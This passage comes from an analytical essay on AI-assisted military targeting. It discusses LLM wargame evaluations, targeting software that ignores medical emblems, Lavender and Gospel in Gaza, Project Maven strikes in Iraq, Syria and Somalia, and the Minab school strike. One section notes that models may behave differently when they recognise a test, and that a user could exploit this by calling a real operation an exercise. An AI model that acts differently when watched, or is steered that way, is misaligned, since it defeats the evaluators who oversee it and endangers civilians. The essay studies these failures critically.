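Li and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring tactics and legality separately. Their tactical score includes force preservation, so a plan that endangers soldiers to spare civilians might score lower on tactics. In practice, the six larger models ranked in the same order on both scores. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, with lawful recommendations in 92 percent of the cases where a legal rule applied, and Llama-4 Maverick came last with 75.6 percent. More capable models may be better at both tasks. The grading could also have contributed to this result, because the three AI models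 that applied the legal experts' checklists were among the models being graded.

A perfect score for legal compliance wouldn't make a system person-first, because the law might permit the air strike in the worked example even though the raid and waiting would both result in fewer deaths.

### Red crosses missing from the tests

Evaluators can also test the software that recognises targets in images. A gap in this testing may endanger some of the people whom the law protects most clearly. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings, and deliberately attacking people or objects that lawfully display them is a war crime. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and argues that the Pentagon's test procedures therefore omit these emblems.

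The article's explanation is that developers train targeting systems mainly to detect threats, using images of combat. The emblems appear to be missing from the training data, or the systems treat them as background. Militaries keep their data secret, so the article offers an informed argument rather than a measured error rate. The argument is plausible because aid workers often resemble soldiers in sensor data. They travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds, use radios heavily and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage.

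A test that scores software only on how well it finds enemy vehicles would not show whether it endangers protected ones. Mistaking an ambulance for an enemy truck would count as one false alarm, the same as mistaking a rock for one. Just Security proposes a pass-or-fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that someone had checked the system against the logos of aid groups working in the area, which are often not protected emblems.

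The test should include hard cases. Fighters sometimes misuse the emblems, and a hospital can lose its protection if fighters attack from it, although the opposing force must normally give a warning before striking. A cross painted on a roof may be invisible to a thermal camera. To find out whether the software uses the emblem, evaluators could show it the same convoy with and without markings, by day and by night, and check whether its recommendation ever changes.

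### From simulated choices to real ones

A model's choice in a simulation is weak evidence of what it will recommend in a war, partly because the model may choose differently when asked again. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see that the answer could vary.

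Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. If a model attacks more readily when a scenario looks like a game, then games like Drinkall's and Payne's exaggerate the danger, and a user could exploit this by telling the model that a real operation is an exercise. Ordinary safety tests would understate the danger if a model behaves better when a scenario looks like a check of its values. The title of a September 2026 paper, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, suggests this second problem.

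The structure of a game can create violence. In Drinkall's simulations, a language model wrote the daily account of what each attack had done, and every country responded to that account. If the model wrote dramatically, it could have made the later days more violent. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this kind of problem "escalation-through-adjudication". In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players fight out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They conclude that nobody yet knows the source of such escalation.

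Fixed lists of options also affect the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A real planning tool could propose such a compromise, and an officer could reject its advice, but none of these tests includes an officer.

An army may also deploy a different version of a model from the one evaluators tested, so the test results may not apply to it. Li and colleagues compressed small models to run faster on a laptop, as an army might for use near the front. After compression, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's recommendations that were lawful fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent.

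Simulations are better at exposing failures than at ruling them out. If a model bombs a refugee camp in a game, its developers know that it can recommend such an attack and can look for the cause. If it doesn't, it might still do so under a different deadline, narrator or wording. Matlin therefore accepts wargames as stress tests but not as proof that a model is safe to use in planning. For that proof, Matlin wants a separate safety case that outsiders can audit.

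Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system with the same instructions, documents and tools its users will have. For a targeting system, evaluators would also need to have trained officers use it, give them as much time as they would have in a war, and count the civilians harmed by the attacks they approve.

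## What AI targeting systems in use have shown

Armies have already given officers AI targeting tools to use under wartime pressure in Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Iran. The evidence is limited because these wars were not experiments and the armies keep most of their records secret. But officers, journalists and casualty monitors have revealed enough to compare the purpose of some of the systems with whose deaths their users counted.

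### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza, *Gospel* for buildings and *Lavender* for people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024.

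According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave nearly all of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known members, so innocent habits that members shared, such as changing phones often, could raise a non-member's score. Commanders set a cut-off, and the people above it, who at one stage numbered 37,000, became potential targets.

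The army checked a sample of several hundred names, judged Lavender about 90 percent accurate, and then let officers rely on its list without reviewing the evidence for each person. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

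Two of the officers who spoke to Abraham said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant on the list, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The New York Times later reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Gersten said the American limit for a low-level Islamic State commander was typically zero civilian deaths.

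If Lavender had been perfectly accurate, no one would have been wrongly listed, but these limits would still have allowed the army to kill families. The limits applied to each strike, not to the war as a whole. If the army had killed 15 civilians along with every person on the list, 555,000 civilians would have died, about a quarter of Gaza's population, without any strike exceeding the limit.

The civilian estimates for each strike were rough too. Officers told Abraham that, to save time, the army often took the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left, without checking the building. Another program alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home, where he was easier to find but his children were likely to be present. After a strike on a junior militant, the army usually didn't check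 who had died, so although the system kept count of militants, its only figure for civilians was the estimate made before the strike.

The Israeli military disputed much of this. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it weighs military advantage against expected civilian harm for each strike, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

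The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A database can be an aid to analysts under the army's written rules yet work as a target list in practice if an analyst has 20 seconds for each name. But Abraham's officers were anonymous and spoke mainly about the early part of the war, and no outsider has examined the software. GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026) reports that US officials who had studied Israel's methods told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict but was leaning towards autonomous processes.

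More than 75,000 people are thought to have died in Gaza since the war began, according to a Newcastle University commentary (2026). Nobody has published how many of them died in strikes that Lavender or Gospel proposed, so the total can't show how much the software contributed.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with *computer vision*, software that recognises objects in images. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines that software's results with radar, intercepted communications and other data on one screen.

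On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to particular strikes.

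A strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother had to identify his remains. In late 2024 the US military reported that the operation had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an Independent article reprinted by Newswav. In July 2025 the military confirmed only one death, that of a man whose family it had contacted. The family had received a letter of condolence that did not explain the strike, and al-Rawi's brother says they received no compensation.

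When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the death, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described, which would mean it can't rule out AI as a cause. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

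The military could record whether the intelligence on a target was produced with AI. Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon, said in 2025 that it had a standard label for such intelligence. If that label stayed with the target's record up to the strike, an investigator could look it up afterwards.

Al-Rawi's death may be the first civilian death in an AI-assisted strike that any military has acknowledged. It doesn't show that the software made a mistake, because the car may have been the right target and al-Rawi a bystander. In that case, better image recognition would not have saved him, but someone watching the street might have.

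### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate falls below 30 percent. Manson reports that the first models sometimes scored below 10 percent in unfamiliar terrain.

These figures don't mean that 40 percent of strikes hit the wrong target. Software that is often wrong can still help if analysts use it to decide where to look and then check what they find, but it becomes dangerous when they treat its output as confirmation.

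A correct detection can also lead to a civilian's death. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article The Intercept published with Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe an attack nearby. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

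If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people were wrong about who was inside it. An alert about an unknown vehicle 300 metres away was valuable protection for the troops at the compound. But an accuracy score for vehicle detection would count this alert as a success and would not reflect the two men's deaths.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of AI targeting say it makes strikes more precise. Shabibi tested this claim with Airwars's records from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is still classified (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article).

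The table gives the results from The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
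| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

Shabibi acknowledges that other things changed too. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed the rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let more junior commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. An earlier count by Airwars shows strikes in Somalia rising from July 2017, five months before Maven arrived. Maven can't have caused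 that first rise, and looser rules could explain much of what followed.

The share of harmful strikes rose from about 9 of 64 before Maven to 31 or slightly more of 153 afterwards, but chance could also easily produce a rise of that size.

The comparison therefore can't show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, but it supports the article's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. Anyone who believes Maven reduced harm would have to argue that civilian deaths would have risen even further without it. The Pentagon could test this by recording which strikes used Maven and comparing them with strikes made without it under the same rules.

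Given these figures, an army and a Somali village could disagree about whether the tool had worked. Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, and the number of strikes more than doubled. A commander can judge how careful the force is from the harm per strike, but the villagers' safety depends on the total harm.

Maven's developers trained its early models on drone footage from Somalia, a choice that may reflect whose safety counted. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. Those risks were lower for the military, but not for a Somali farmer whom the software might mistake for a fighter.

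### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* says three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

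Iranian officials reported at least 165 deaths, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and at least 175, according to The New York Times (2026). CNN reported a later Iranian count of 182, including 168 children. Airwars estimated between 157 and 168 deaths. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The totals are fairly close, but the later Iranian count includes 45 more children than Airwars could name. Airwars' list is better documented, although researchers working from public sources may have missed some victims.

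The school building had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The base, a lawful target, was still in use next door. Between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced off the building, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times also show a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the record that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed to Central Command still listed the building as a military target, and officers there used that record to set the missile's coordinates.

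The military had several chances to catch the error:

- *Fresh images.* When a DIA record is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against recent satellite images. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that it was not yet clear why this had not happened.
- *An analyst's note.* An analyst had recorded that the site was a school, but in a separate tool that did not connect to the main target database. The Decoder, drawing on reports by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, describes flaws in that database and delays in moving to its replacement.
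- *Automatic warnings.* The software for developing targets displayed alerts that old records needed checking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that analysts could not update everything before the attack. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, as sources told CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

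A higher weight on civilian lives would not have prevented this strike. The record described a military building, so an officer relying on it would have expected few or no civilian deaths to weigh. Software set to weight an Iranian child's life equally with an American soldier's would still have allowed the strike. The choice between protecting the state and protecting persons mattered earlier, when the military decided how much effort to put into finding out who was in the building.

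### What the investigation has released

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit a school. President Trump had blamed Iran, but by 11 March preliminary findings that the United States was responsible had reached the press. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and in May the head of Central Command said that the inquiry was nearly over (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress were still demanding the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

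By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the intelligence about a strike. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent case, and said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers still choosing targets in Iran. A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the usual review and was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The official may well be right, but officers could have used a short interim warning about old records during the war.

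Lawyers have reached fairly firm conclusions without the full report. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. Just Security agrees that the military probably broke its duty to verify targets, because the site was easy to observe and had been a school for about ten years. It considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely, since nobody seems to have known that the building was a school, and dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge.

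That analysis appeared before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. The warnings strengthen the case for dereliction, because the commanders knew some of their information was old. But the warnings don't show that anyone meant to hit a school, since an alert that a record needs checking doesn't indicate what the check would find.

### Whether AI caused the error

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error and outdated data. The US military had made much the same mistake in 1999, when it relied on outdated maps and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on the bureaucracy behind the strike, notes that early coverage focused on whether Claude, the Anthropic model then built into Maven, had selected the school.

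The officials' explanation makes it unlikely that software misclassified images of the school as a barracks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for AI. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls that role unclear but writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Just Security suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have passed on the old classification and made it look more reliable than it was. An officer who sees a building on a ranked list, with a weapon already matched to it, may assume that someone has checked it.

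Even if AI handled the school's record correctly, it may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets. Investigators could examine this by comparing how many records each analyst had to review in this campaign and in earlier ones. No published finding includes that comparison.

### How speed and volume squeeze out checking

AI makes it much quicker to find a possible target, but often no quicker to confirm that a building's record is still accurate. Checks can therefore become less thorough without anyone deciding that civilians matter less. Suppose ten analysts can each check ten targets a day. If software generates 80, they can check them all. If it generates 500 and commanders want to strike 400, the analysts must either leave 300 unchecked or spend a quarter of the usual time on each.

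The real increases have been larger than that. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system then produced 100 a day. One of Abraham's officers described constant pressure to supply more. In Iran, the United States hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, another reprint from The Independent.

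When the objective is the number of targets struck, checking records appears only as a delay. In a hypothetical set of 500 old records, one fails to show that a building has 150 civilians inside, and each record takes half an hour to check. Checking all 500 takes 250 hours of analysts' time and saves 150 lives, or one life for every 100 minutes of work. A commander judged on the number of strikes would count the 250 hours as lost time and leave out the lives saved.

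Even a strongly state-first system should usually make these checks. Each unchecked strike in the example kills an average of 0.3 civilians. If the delay from checking causes an average of 0.01 deaths on the state's own side, the check is worthwhile whenever a civilian's life is weighted above about 0.033 of a soldier's. A system that weighted it at a twentieth would still order the check. The Minab strike brought the United States no military benefit either. The check needed to protect the children was also needed to avoid wasting expensive missiles on a building that Iran's navy had left years before.

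Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval doesn't solve the problem if the approver has no time to investigate, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Errors can also build up before anyone is asked to approve a target. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual study by Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, follows AI through each stage of an attack. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, told Democracy Now! that militaries link several AI programs together, so one program's mistake becomes the next one's input. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time.

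Khlaaf cites an Israeli translation program that confused the Arabic for "payment" with "payload" and led to people being put on a target list, though someone caught the error. Khlaaf also argues that using software with 30 to 60 percent accuracy is little different from attacking indiscriminately. This goes too far as a general claim, because analysts may reject most of the false detections, but it is much more convincing when they have only seconds to do so.

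A designer could make the check compulsory by having the software withhold a target until someone confirms an old record, and record the name of anyone who overrides the check. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) also calls for a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A strike on a building that has stood in the same place for decades can usually wait half an hour for a check, but the delay could be dangerous when a mobile launcher is about to fire, so the rule might exempt urgent threats.

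### The case for AI targeting

Military officials argue that speed saves lives. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans still make every final decision to fire. As Klare describes the officials' view, Maven's speed in selecting targets let US forces disable Iran's weapons quickly and keep Iran from rebuilding them. A missile launcher destroyed early can't later kill soldiers at a base or families in a nearby city. Whitworth said that a team of 20 using Maven and Palantir's software had outperformed the 2,000 people who handled targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

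Many of the people who built and used Maven also wanted to protect civilians. In an interview carried by Techyes, Manson said she had found in her reporting that many military operators hoped to save American lives and reduce civilian harm. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

These claims are plausible, but the public evidence for them is about speed and output. No military has published a comparison of civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI. Cooper says humans make the final decision, but humans also made the decision at Minab, using a false record. The smaller team could benefit civilians if the army moved the other analysts to checking targets, but harm them if it simply did without those analysts.

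Minab is also a good argument for using more AI, but differently. The school had been online for years and appeared on public maps. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will automatically compare military records with services such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to review. Such a program could have checked every building on the target list overnight. But it would have saved the children only if commanders had acted on its alert instead of bypassing it as they did others.
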